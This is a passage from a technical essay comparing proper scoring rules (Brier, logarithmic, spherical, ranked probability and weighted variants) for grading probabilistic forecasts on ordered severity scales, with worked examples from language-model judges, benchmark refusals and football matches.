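| Narrow | (0, 0, 0.55, 0.45, 0) | 0.605 | 0.799 |

Near and Far tie on both scores, and both beat Cautious. The Brier score does use the probabilities of the wrong levels, but only their sizes. Near and Far each put 0.4 on one wrong level and 0.1 on another, so their sums of squares are equal regardless of which levels those are.

Narrow does better than Scattered on the logarithmic score because it gives the true level more probability, 0.45 against 0.40. It does worse on the Brier score because it puts 0.55 on one wrong level, while Scattered spreads its 0.60 across several. Hilfiker and colleagues observe that the Brier penalty is lower when the misplaced probability is spread evenly. With five levels and 0.40 on the true one, the penalty ranges from 0.45 to 0.72, depending on how the forecaster distributes the other 0.60.

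An engineer might well agree with the logarithmic score here, since Narrow puts all its probability on levels 3 and 4 while Scattered rules out no level. But the agreement would be luck, because neither of Narrow's scores would change if it had put its 0.55 on level 1 instead.

### One confident miss

The scores differ most when a model gives the true level almost no probability. This table assumes that the rest goes to a single wrong level:

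| Probability of the true level | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.620 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 1.960 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 1.996 | 6.91 |
| 0.000001 | 2.000 | 13.82 |
| 0 | 2 | infinite |

Each factor of ten adds 2.30 to the logarithmic penalty. The Brier penalty has almost nowhere left to go after 0.01.

Comparing two models, Steady and Bold, on 100 items shows how this affects an average. Steady assigns probability 0.85 to the true level on every item. Bold assigns it 0.9 on 99 items and 0.001 on the last. Both always assign the remaining probability to one wrong level.

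| Average over 100 items | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.045 | 0.163 |
| Bold, if it had no miss | 0.020 | 0.105 |
| Bold, with its one miss | 0.040 | 0.173 |

A single miss puts Bold behind Steady on the logarithmic score, though not on the Brier score. That item accounts for a large share of both totals: half of Bold's Brier total and about 40% of its logarithmic total. Lowering the probability on the true level further would affect mainly the logarithmic score. If Bold had given that level one in a million, its logarithmic average would be 0.242 and its Brier average would still be 0.040. At zero, its logarithmic average would be infinite regardless of the other 99 items.

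Greenberg, who was designing an app that trains people to make calibrated predictions, regards this as a defect. Beginners make terrible forecasts and need to be able to recover from them, and he suspects that a few enormous losses would scare people away from justified confidence. That fear doesn't apply to a language model, but the difficulty of recovering from a terrible forecast also affects benchmarks, where one or two outliers can decide a comparison that should rest on many predictions.

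There is also a good case for the logarithmic score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones. Suppose one report in 100 describes a critical incident and a model puts the chance at one in 10,000. Its expected Brier score is about 1% higher than if it had given the true rate, a difference too small to notice on most test sets. Its expected logarithmic score is about 65% higher. If the rare level is the reason for having the scale, an evaluator who reports only a Brier score may never notice the model's error.

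*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a related example, using the halved Brier score. Half the questions are coin-tosses and half concern events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin-tosses averages 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but cuts the coin-toss penalty from 0.25 to 0.15 scores better, averaging about 0.1. Switching to the logarithmic score helps only somewhat. The maximum gain on a 5% question is 19% of the maximum gain on a coin-toss under the Brier score, and 29% under the logarithmic score.

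### Floors, clipping and rounding

Almost everyone who uses the logarithmic score in practice caps the penalty, which changes both the ranking and the incentive. According to Decision Science News, Robert Winkler treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when computing the penalty in experiments published in 1971. Work on language models has used the same threshold.

The floor on probabilities can change the ranking. Suppose Bold had assigned its missed outcome a probability of exactly zero. With a floor of 0.01, its average logarithmic score is 0.150, which beats Steady's. With a floor of 0.001, its average is 0.173, which is worse than Steady's. A published logarithmic score therefore means little unless the floor set in the evaluation code is reported with it.

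*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a language-model agent to forecast events, proves that putting a floor on the probability of the true outcome makes the logarithmic score improper. The counterexample is a forecaster who thinks an outcome is less likely than the floor. With a floor of 0.001, the penalty if that outcome happens is 6.91 whether the forecaster reported 0.0005 or zero. Reporting zero leaves slightly more probability for the likely outcome, so it lowers the expected penalty. With two outcomes, this holds even above the floor, for any belief up to about 0.27%. A forecaster who believes 0.2%, for example, expects a penalty of 0.0144 for reporting 0.2% and 0.0138 for reporting zero. The gain never exceeds about 0.001 per case. The main experiments in *AlphaBet* avoid the problem by training on the Brier score, which needs no floor.

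Clipping at both ends is safer. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) clip every yes-or-no probability to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring it, so a model gains nothing by claiming certainty instead of reporting 0.999. The clipped rule is proper but not strictly proper: honest reporting is still a best strategy but not the only one, because every report below 0.001 gets the same score. A model therefore has no reason to learn the difference between one in 1,000 and one in a million. On scales with more levels, evaluators can raise small probabilities to the floor and divide all the probabilities by the new total, but this leaves a slight advantage to reporting zero.

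*LLM eBay* (2026), which proposes a marketplace for fine-tuned language models, gives a general bound on the effect of capping the worst score. If the cap adds at most $\eta$ to the expected score of any nearby report, an honest report's expected score is within $2\eta$ of the best report's. A cap that rarely takes effect therefore does little to weaken the incentive to report honestly, though it can still change a ranking substantially, as Bold's zero shows.

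Rounding without a floor has the opposite effect. With Jev's two decimals, a level that the model considers 0.4% likely is reported as zero, and the logarithmic penalty is infinite if that level turns out to be true. A forecaster that knows its reports will be rounded this way should assign at least 0.01 to every level it thinks possible. On a five-level scale, the same rounding changes a Brier score by at most about 0.02. Repeated sampling makes the problem worse, since ten draws usually miss a level that the judge rates at 5%. If that level really has a 5% chance of being true, it alone causes an infinite penalty in about 3% of cases.

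Wrong labels are another reason to avoid extreme probabilities. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* analyzes a model in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fraction $\eta$ of the recorded binary outcomes is flipped. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities averages $\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta$ on the logarithmic score. A forecaster who does the same but limits reports to between $2\eta/(1+2\eta)$ and $1 - 2\eta/(1+2\eta)$ does better by $2\eta - \ln(1+2\eta)$. If 5% of labels are wrong, the best such limits are 9% and 91%, and the gain is 0.005.

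With noisy labels, a strictly proper score remains strictly proper for the recorded label, but that label can differ from the event. This description seems more exact than the paper's conclusion that label noise stops scoring rules from being strictly proper. If 5% of labels are flipped, a recorded "yes" always has a probability of at least 5%, and the best report under either score takes that into account. Ignoring the noise worsens the expected Brier score by at most 0.005 per case, but it can worsen the expected logarithmic score without limit as the report approaches 0 or 1.

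### The only local score

A score is local if it depends only on the probability given to the level that occurred. The logarithmic score is local and the Brier score is not, as Scattered and Cautious show: they tie on one and not on the other. With three or more levels the logarithmic score has essentially no company. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, state the theorem, which they credit to José Bernardo (1979). A local score is proper if and only if it has the form

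$$S(p, y) = a(y) - \lambda \ln p_y, \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

and it is then strictly proper. The constant $\lambda$ amounts to a choice of units. The term $a(y)$ adds a fixed amount for each true level, whatever the forecast, so it cannot affect a comparison on the same cases.

The reason is simplest when the penalty $f(p_y)$ is smooth and the same for every level. Suppose an honest forecaster moves a tiny amount of probability from level $i$ to level $j$. If honesty is optimal, the expected loss on $i$ must balance the expected gain on $j$, so $q_i f'(q_i) = q_j f'(q_j)$. With three or more levels, this must hold for every pair of probabilities that sum to less than 1, so $x f'(x)$ must be constant, which is true only for a logarithm. With two levels, the condition relates $q$ only to $1 - q$, so many other functions satisfy it. One is the Brier score, which equals $2(1 - p_y)^2$ in this case.

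The linear score is local but not logarithmic, so the theorem explains why it is not strictly proper. The theorem also means that a strictly proper score that gives credit for near misses must depend on more than the probability of the true level, though whether evaluators should want such credit is disputed.

Because the logarithmic score is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the true level, it is safe only if somebody checks that the probabilities sum to 1. A chat model that writes 0.4 beside each of five levels gets a penalty of 0.916 whichever level is true, while the same answer rescaled to 0.2 gets 1.609. The Brier score penalizes the mistake, giving the inflated answer a penalty of 1.0 and the rescaled one 0.8.

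### Other choices of curvature

Gneiting and Raftery show that any bounded, strictly convex function of the probabilities generates a strictly proper score, so the supply is endless. The spherical score divides the probability of the true level by the length of the forecast vector. As a penalty it is

$$1 - \frac{p_y}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}},$$

which stays between 0 and 1. Near and Far get 0.228, Cautious 0.314, Scattered 0.200 and Narrow 0.367. Scattered now comes first of the five, ahead of Near and Far, which no other score so far has produced. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes two wider families with an adjustable exponent, one containing the Brier score and the other the spherical.

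For yes-or-no events the beta family makes the choice more transparent. Imagine many users of a forecast, each of whom acts when the probability exceeds a personal threshold $c$. Acting needlessly costs such a user $c$, and failing to act when the event happens costs $1 - c$. A score can add up these losses over all thresholds, with a weight $w(c)$ for how much each one matters:

$$S(p, \text{yes}) = \int_p^1 (1 - c)\, w(c)\, dc, \qquad S(p, \text{no}) = \int_0^p c\, w(c)\, dc .$$

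The beta family gives each threshold $c$ a weight proportional to $c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}$. Equal weights ($\alpha = \beta = 1$) give a penalty of $(1-p)^2/2$ when the event happens, which is the Brier score up to a constant. The weight $1/(c(1-c))$ gives $-\ln p$, the logarithmic score. Its penalty can be infinite because this weight grows without limit towards 0 and 1. The logarithmic score therefore suits users with extreme thresholds, such as someone who would act on a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

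*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) uses the Brier score, the logarithmic score and Beta(2,4) to grade an AI agent's running estimates of whether it will finish its task. Turtel and colleagues trained models on five scores, including Beta(2,8), which concentrates its weight at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8), which concentrates it around one half. On a severity scale, an evaluator might care mainly about whether an incident reaches level 4, and would wake an engineer at a 10% chance of it. The evaluator could score that single question with a weight that peaks near 0.1.

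## The ranked probability score and distance between levels

A five-level severity scale contains four yes-or-no questions. Is the incident at level 1? Is it at level 2 or lower, at level 3 or lower, at level 4 or lower? A forecast distribution already answers all four, because the cumulative probability $F_k$ is the forecaster's probability that the level is at most $k$. The ranked probability score (RPS) takes the one-term Brier score of each answer and adds them up. Write $O_k$ for the correct answer, 1 if the true level is at most $k$ and 0 if it is higher. Then

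$$\mathrm{RPS}(p, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (F_k - O_k)^2 .$$

For the incident whose true level was 4, the correct answers are no, no, no and yes. These are the penalties of the five forecasts from the previous section, question by question:

| Forecast | At most 1? | At most 2? | At most 3? | At most 4? | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
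| Narrow | 0 | 0 | 0.3025 | 0 | 0.3025 |
| Scattered | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.2025 | 0.0225 | 0.3375 |
| Far | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.66 |

Near and Far tied on the Brier and logarithmic scores, and both beat Cautious. On the RPS, Cautious finishes just behind Near and well ahead of Far. Far does worse because the 0.4 it put on level 1 is on the wrong side of three boundaries and is penalized at each one. The RPS also depends on where Narrow put its 0.55. If Narrow had put it on level 1 instead of level 3, its penalty would have tripled to 0.9075.

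The RPS runs from 0 to $K-1$, and a forecaster reaches the maximum by being certain of one end of the scale when the other end is true. With two levels there is only one boundary, so the RPS equals the one-term Brier score, which is half the Brier score summed over both outcomes. In *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*, Guan and Tung (2026) forecast only winners and losers, so each of their scores is both an RPS and a Brier score.

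Epstein's 1969 formula looks quite different from the simpler sum over boundaries, which Carvalho and colleagues take from a 1970 paper by Murphy. As printed in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013), Epstein's formula gives 1 to the best possible forecast and 0 to the worst, and it has a separate term for the distance between forecast and outcome. It simplifies to $1 - \mathrm{RPS}/(K-1)$.

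### What an honest forecaster can expect

Suppose the levels really occur with probabilities $q$, and let $G_k = q_1 + \dots + q_k$ be the true cumulative probability. The answer to question $k$ is yes with probability $G_k$, so the expected penalty on that question is

$$G_k (1 - F_k)^2 + (1 - G_k) F_k^2 = (F_k - G_k)^2 + G_k (1 - G_k).$$

Adding up the boundaries gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \,\mathrm{RPS}(p, k) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (F_k - G_k)^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} G_k (1 - G_k).$$

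The forecaster can affect only the first sum, which is zero when $F_k = G_k$ at every boundary and positive otherwise. Since each $p_k$ is the difference between two neighbouring cumulative probabilities, matching at every boundary means $p = q$. The RPS is therefore strictly proper.

The judge who believed (0.40, 0.15, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30) can expect these penalties:

| Report | Expected RPS |
|---|---|
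| The honest belief | 0.9375 |
| 0.2 on every level | 1.01 |
| Certainty about level 2 | 1.55 |
| Certainty about level 1 | 1.75 |

The last two figures match the expected absolute errors given earlier because a forecaster who is certain of one level gets an RPS equal to the number of levels by which it misses. The judge gets a better expected score by reporting its whole belief, but if it had to claim certainty about one level, it should choose the median, level 2, under the RPS and the mode, level 1, under the Brier score.

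The first sum also gives the expected penalty for a misreport. Moving 0.1 of probability to a neighbouring level adds a penalty of 0.01, and moving it from one end of the scale to the other adds 0.04, because it crosses four boundaries. Under the Brier score, either move adds 0.02. As with the Brier score, the penalty stays the same if belief and report are swapped. Krüger (2026) derives this symmetric penalty in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* for a family of rules called kernel scores, which all start from a measure of distance between outcomes.

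For the RPS that distance is the number of levels between two outcomes, and the score becomes

$$\mathrm{RPS}(p, y) = \sum_{j} p_j\, |j - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} p_i\, p_j\, |i - j| .$$

The first part is the average distance of the forecast from the true level. On its own it would be improper, like the linear score, because the judge would do best by putting all the probability on the median. The second part subtracts half the average distance between two levels drawn independently from the forecast, which reduces the penalty when the forecast is spread out. Near gets 0.5 − 0.33, Cautious 0.6 − 0.42 and Far 1.4 − 0.74.

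If every pair of different levels is one step apart, the same formula gives half the Brier score. Hilfiker and colleagues define a score for forecasts over the points of any network, based on the electrical resistance between points when every link is a unit resistor. Their score is the RPS when the levels form a line, and the Brier score up to a constant when every level is linked to every other. An evaluator who uses the Brier score on a severity scale in effect treats all wrong levels as equally far from the right one.

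### A definition of "more distant"

A score is sensitive to distance if it improves when probability moves towards the true level. Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein made this precise in 1970, and Carvalho and colleagues restate his definition. Let $p$ and $p'$ be two different forecasts with cumulative probabilities $F$ and $F'$. Then $p'$ is more distant than $p$ from level $j$ if

$$F'_k \ge F_k \;\text{ for } k < j, \qquad F'_k \le F_k \;\text{ for } k \ge j .$$

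This means $p'$ has at least as much probability on the wrong side of every boundary as $p$ does. A forecaster could turn $p'$ into $p$ by moving probability towards $j$ but never past it. A score is sensitive to distance if the more distant forecast always gets the worse score, whichever level is true.

The RPS passes this test. When $j$ is true, the penalty is $F_k^2$ at each boundary below $j$ and $(1 - F_k)^2$ at every other boundary. Each term is at least as large for $p'$ as for $p$, and at least one is larger because the forecasts differ. The Brier and logarithmic scores fail the test because they ignore the order of the levels.

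The definition orders only one of the ten pairs that the five forecasts form, ranking Scattered as more distant than Near. Under it, Far is not more distant than Near, because Near put 0.1 on level 5, above the true level, and Far put nothing there. All the other rankings in the table come from how the RPS weighs an error on one side of the truth against an error on the other.

Because the score squares errors, two small errors add less to the penalty than one large error of the same total size. When level 4 is true, a forecast of (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) has a penalty of 0.25. Near's forecast moves 0.1 from level 3 to level 5, which is equally far from the true level, and its penalty is 0.17. Galdran calls this a hidden preference for symmetric forecasts and gives a case where it outweighs the probability of the true level. On a three-level scale with level 2 true, (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) scores 0.18,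 while (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) scores 0.205, which is worse even though it gives level 2 a higher probability.

Galdran also shows how much the choice of score can change an error analysis. He used each score to rank a neural network's forecasts for retinal photographs, which were graded on five levels of disease. The worst forecast by the RPS leaned towards level 5 for an eye at level 1. The worst by the Brier score put 99% on level 3 when the label was 5, and the worst by the logarithmic score confused level 1 with level 2. Researchers disagree about whether a far miss deserves the larger penalty, and *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against the RPS.

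### The continuous version

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the same idea to quantities such as millimetres of rain. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most $x$, the score asks a yes-or-no question at every point on the line and integrates the squared errors:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[y \le x]\big)^2 dx ,$$

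where $\mathbf{1}[y \le x]$ is 1 if $y \le x$ and 0 otherwise. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits it to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler.

With the five severity levels at the points 1 to 5 on the line, $F(x)$ is flat between neighbouring points, so each gap contributes its squared error times its width. Every width is 1, so the integral equals the RPS. Some AI papers therefore call the score on a graded scale the CRPS. The two scores are equal as long as the levels are one unit apart and nobody has rescaled either one. If an evaluator put level 5 at the point 8, the gap between levels 4 and 5 would be four units wide and its squared error would count four times.

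Neither version needs the scale to have a top level. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) mentions forecasts of the number of deaths in an epidemic, where the sum runs over all whole numbers.

### Every boundary counts the same

*Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* notes that a penalty that grows linearly with the number of levels implies an interval scale, one with equal steps. Krüger lists the RPS as a score for ordered categories and doesn't mention spacing. Both descriptions are fair. An evaluator can compute the RPS from the order alone, and honest reporting is optimal however the levels are spaced. But to compare two imperfect forecasts, the evaluator has to weigh an error at one boundary against an error at another, and the plain sum treats them as equal, which assumes equal spacing.

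So the people who design a scale also decide, perhaps without meaning to, how much each kind of error counts. Suppose they merge levels 4 and 5 into "severe". This removes the last question and its penalties. Near now scores 0.16 and Cautious 0.09, so their order reverses, although neither model's original forecast has changed. Splitting a level can also reverse the order. If the designers divide level 3 into two halves, and each model's level-3 probability is divided evenly between them, Near's score rises to 0.21 and Cautious's only to 0.2025.

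Unused levels also affect the score. If raters never choose level 3 and the models have learned to give it no probability, the questions "at most 2?" and "at most 3?" always have the same answer and the same forecast, so the step from level 2 to level 4 counts double. An unused level at either end of the scale adds nothing once the models have learned to give it no probability.

### The position of the true level

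Giving each of five levels a probability of 0.2 seems the natural way to express total ignorance. Its Brier and logarithmic penalties are the same whichever level is true, but its RPS depends on where the true level lies:

| True level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPS of the uniform forecast | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

On a five-level scale, a forecast that gives every level equal probability receives a penalty of 0.40 if the middle level is true and 1.20 if an end level is. The penalty is the average distance from the true level to a level drawn at random, which is 1.2 for the middle level and 2 for an end level, minus 0.8, half the average distance between two random levels. The penalty is also three times as large at the ends for a better-informed forecaster who spreads the remaining probability evenly. With 0.6 on the true level and 0.1 on each of the others,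 it is 0.10 if level 3 is true and 0.30 if level 1 or 5 is. On longer scales, the ratio of the end penalty to the middle penalty rises from three towards four.

A worked example in Carvalho and colleagues' paper on peer review shows this effect, although they do not remark on it. Reviewers grade a manuscript from 0 to 4, and the method turns each grade into a nearly uniform forecast of the other reviewers' grades, with 2/6 on the reviewer's own grade and 1/6 on each of the others. A reviewer who gave 0 gets a penalty of 0.83 when compared with a colleague who also gave 0, but only 0.50 when compared with one who gave 1. Agreement gets the larger penalty here because grade 1 is nearer the middle of the scale. Honest reviewing is still optimal, but a single comparison does not measure how well two reviewers agree.

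Averages over a dataset inherit this dependence. Take one set of labels that clusters in the middle, with shares of 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5%, and another in which most cases are mild, with 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%:

| Labels | Uniform forecast | Base rates as forecast | Reduction in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly middle | 0.56 | 0.47 | 16% |
| Mostly mild | 0.97 | 0.54 | 45% |

A raw RPS of 0.55 would be barely better than a uniform guess on the first set and much better than one on the second. Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same cases. Dividing by the penalty of a uniform forecast doesn't remove the problem, because a model that always forecasts the base rates would have a skill of 16% on one set and 45% on the other. Šuppa and Kopčan measured RPS skill on their two graded suites against a uniform forecast and Brier skill against the base rates. They compared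 only the order of the models under each score, which was sensible because the references differ.

Under the RPS or any other strictly proper score, weighting cases by their true level shifts the best report away from what the forecaster believes. An evaluator might do this by averaging the scores within each true level and then weighting the levels equally, so that rare levels count as much as common ones. If cases at level 5 count double, a forecaster who believes level 5 has a 10% chance does best by reporting about 18%.

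Refusals make the same problem worse. A benchmark has to score a model that declines to answer, and one option is to treat the refusal as a uniform forecast. Every refusal then receives a penalty of 0.80 under the Brier score. Under the RPS, a model that declines to rate the most toxic texts receives a penalty of 1.20 for each, and a model that declines to rate borderline ones receives 0.40. If each refuses a tenth of the items, their average penalties differ by 0.08 for that reason alone. A refusal can also score better than an answer that is off by one level. If level 3 is true, the penalty is 0.40 for refusing and 1 for certainty about level 2. If level 5 is true, refusing is worse, with a penalty of 1.20 compared with 1 for certainty about level 4.

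A fixed penalty for every refusal avoids this, but if the penalty is too small, some judges do better by refusing. The expected RPS of an honest report is $\sum_k G_k(1-G_k)$, which on five levels can be as high as 1.00. The judge with the divided belief above expects 0.9375 for an honest answer, so it does better by refusing if the penalty is 0.80. With a penalty of 1.00 or more, no judge can expect to gain by refusing.

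A forecaster can guarantee an RPS of exactly 1.00 by putting 0.5 on each end of the scale. Every cumulative probability is then 0.5, so each boundary adds 0.25 whichever level is correct. This split is therefore the forecast that gets the same RPS for every outcome, whereas for the Brier and logarithmic scores that forecast is the uniform one. *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation* constructs families of strictly proper, distance-sensitive scores that let the evaluator choose this baseline, for instance the base rates.

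### Weights, normalisation and logarithms

An evaluator who thinks some boundaries matter more than others can weight them:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} w_k (F_k - O_k)^2 .$$

scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation of a software library, describes this extension. The weighted score stays strictly proper if the evaluator fixes the weights in advance and makes them all positive. A boundary with zero weight leaves the score proper but not strictly so, because the forecaster can report anything there. The weights belong to the questions and not to the answers, so they do not distort reports in the way that extra weight on level-5 cases does.

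If an on-call engineer wakes up only for levels 4 and 5, the boundary between 3 and 4 deserves extra weight. Doubling its weight gives scores of 0.27 for Cautious, 0.33 for Near and 0.91 for Far. Any weight above about 1.14 puts Cautious ahead of Near, so their order under the plain RPS deserves little confidence. Weighting a boundary is equivalent to changing the distance between the levels on either side of it. For example, giving the top boundary a weight of 3 has the same effect as placing level 5 three units above level 4 in the CRPS.

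Many papers divide the sum by $K-1$ so that it lies between 0 and 1. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026), which uses the RPS to build sets of plausible levels, says that this makes the score "independent of the number of classes". That holds for the range but not for the values inside it. The following table assumes that all levels are equally common:

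| Levels | Uniform forecast, plain | Uniform forecast, divided | Certain and one level off, plain | Certain and one level off, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.11 |

On a single scale, the division does not change any rankings. It matters when a benchmark averages over rubrics of different lengths, as it might with a model like Jev, whose rubrics have 2 to 10 levels. Without the division, long rubrics dominate the average. With it, a one-level miss on a ten-level rubric counts a ninth as much as a wrong yes-or-no answer. This is reasonable if the ten levels divide the same range more finely, but too lenient if they cover a wider one.

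Galdran proposes a larger change, the squared absolute RPS. It adds up the absolute errors at the boundaries, divides by $K-1$ and squares the result, which removes the preference for symmetry and makes the penalty grow with the square of the distance. This score is not proper, although Galdran says it is. If a forecaster assigns probabilities of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) to three levels, reporting them honestly gives an expected penalty of 0.232, while reporting certainty about the middle level, which the forecaster considers the least likely, gives 0.200.

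The ranked logarithmic score keeps the boundary questions and replaces the squared error with a logarithm:

$$-\sum_{k < y} \ln (1 - F_k) \;-\; \sum_{k=y}^{K-1} \ln F_k .$$

The ranked logarithmic score is strictly proper and sensitive to distance, by the same boundary-by-boundary reasoning as for the RPS. Meteorologists call the logarithmic score the ignorance score, and Tödter and Ahrens (2012), in *Generalization of information-based concepts in forecast verification*, discuss its ranked version and add a continuous version modelled on the CRPS. The ranked logarithmic scores are 0.616 for Near, 0.713 for Cautious, 0.799 for Narrow, 1.280 for Scattered and 1.897 for Far, the same order as under the RPS.

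The two scores differ most at boundaries where nearly all cases fall on one side. A small error in $F_k$ there is penalized much more heavily under the ranked logarithmic score, so it suits an evaluator who worries about a rare top level. Its penalty can still be infinite, though less often than the ordinary logarithmic score's. If a judge sampled ten times answers 3 five times and 5 five times, and the true level is 4, the ordinary logarithmic penalty is infinite because the judge never answered 4. The ranked penalty is only 1.386, because the ten answers split evenly on "at most 3?" and "at most 4?" and are all right on the other two questions. If all ten answers are 3, both penalties are infinite.

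## Whether a near miss should score better than a far miss

A home win, a draw and an away win have a natural order. When the home team leads by one goal, the visitors need one goal for a draw and two for a win. In *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (2012), Constantinou and Fenton argued that a score for football forecasts must reflect this order, so after a home win it should penalize probability on the away win more than probability on the draw. They reviewed nine earlier studies, found that none had used such a score, and recommended Epstein's ranked probability score (RPS).

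Galdran applies the same reasoning to medical images. Suppose a patient is at the mildest of three stages of a disease, and two forecasts both give that stage a probability of 1/4. One puts the remaining 3/4 on the middle stage, and the other puts it on the most severe. The Brier and logarithmic scores rate the two forecasts equally, although a doctor who believed the forecast of severe disease could do the patient real harm. The RPS penalty is twice as large for the forecast of severe disease as for the other.

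The opposing view is that a forecaster should be judged only on the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Edward Wheatcroft defends this view in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, and Du defends it for forecasts in general. Both recommend the logarithmic score, since no other strictly proper score depends only on that probability when there are three or more possible outcomes.

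### Five football matches

Constantinou and Fenton support their case with five imaginary matches. For each they give two forecasts, α and β, and a result, and they hold that any valid score must rank α first. The table shows the matches as Wheatcroft reprints them, with the forecast that each score ranks first:

| Match | α (home, draw, away) | β (home, draw, away) | Result | Logarithmic | Brier | RPS |
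|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | Home | α | α | α |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | Home | α | α | α |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Draw | tie | α | α |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) | (0.6, 0.15, 0.25) | Home | tie | tie | α |
| 5 | (0.57, 0.33, 0.10) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Home | β | β | α |

Only the RPS gives the same ranking as Constantinou and Fenton every time. Wheatcroft replies that one result cannot show which forecast was better. If the home team in match 1 really had a 90% chance, β was the better forecast and the result happened to favour α. That is true, but a scoring rule still has to score each forecast after a single match, and propriety limits what those scores can be.

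In matches 1 and 2, propriety alone guarantees that α scores at least as well as β. In match 1, α is certain of the result that occurred. No report can do better under a proper score, because certainty is the honest report for someone who knows the result. In match 2, α is a blend of 40% β and 60% certainty of a home win. If α is the true distribution, α must do at least as well on average as β. But in the 40% of cases that follow β, α cannot beat β on average, because β is the honest report there. So α must do at least as well as β in the other 60%, when the home team wins. Under a strictly proper score, it must do better.

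The other three matches call for a value judgment, because the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, ranks α first in none of them. Match 4 isolates the effect of distance. Both forecasts give a home win the same probability, but α gives 0.85 to "home win or draw" while β gives 0.75. A weighted RPS with any positive weight on the boundary between a draw and an away win ranks α first. Someone should accept this ranking if they think the order of the results matters, but not if they think only the home win counts.

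The ranking in Match 5 also depends on how the evaluator weights the two boundaries. α is slightly worse than β on "home win" (0.57 against 0.60) and better on "home win or draw" (0.90 against 0.80). α has the slightly better plain RPS (0.195 against 0.200), but β scores better if the home-win boundary gets more than about 1.2 times the weight of the other. β also scores better if three percentage points of α's forecast move from the draw to the away win. Wheatcroft uses a change of this kind to argue that the preference for α is somewhat arbitrary.

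Constantinou and Fenton defend their choice in match 5 with the example of a gambler who wants to bet that the home team will not lose. Wheatcroft answers that such a gambler should add up the home-win and draw probabilities and score the resulting yes-or-no forecast. This seems right, because the bet depends only on the boundary between a draw and a home loss, while the RPS also counts the boundary between a home win and a draw.

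Still, anyone who accepts the ranking in match 4 must also accept some cases like match 5. If 0.01 of α's probability in match 4 moves from the home win to the draw, its RPS rises from 0.183 to 0.191. That is still well below β's 0.223, although α now gives the actual result less probability than β does. Any continuous score that rewards near misses will sometimes do this.

### What a result is evidence of

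MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, argues for locality by asking how anyone can presume to score the probabilities of outcomes that did not happen. In his example, Brazil beats Ghana. One forecaster had given probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to a Brazilian win, a draw and a loss, and a second had given 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The first forecaster gave the win a lower probability but gets the better Brier score, 0.38 against 0.405 (lower is better), because they spread the rest more evenly. The example counts against the Brier score more than against distance, because the RPS, like the logarithmic score, ranks the second forecaster higher, with 0.20 against 0.29.

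Du's objection does apply to the RPS. He calls a score "implausible" if, for any ratio however large, one forecast can give the outcome that many times the probability another does and still score worse. He shows that the continuous RPS and the continuous versions of the Brier and spherical scores all have this property. His main example is a forecast with two peaks, and it carries over to a severity scale. Suppose the true level is 3:

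| Forecast for levels 1 to 5 | Probability of level 3 | RPS | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.45, 0.10, 0.45, 0) | 0.10 | 0.405 | 2.30 |
| (0, 0, 0.40, 0, 0.60) | 0.40 | 0.720 | 0.92 |

The two-peaked forecast gave level 3 almost no probability, yet its RPS is by far the better of the two. If the true level had been 2 or 4, which the forecast favoured, its RPS would have been worse, at 0.505. Du remarks that a developer in this position would hope for an outcome with a low forecast probability, because the score is best when the outcome falls at the forecast's median.

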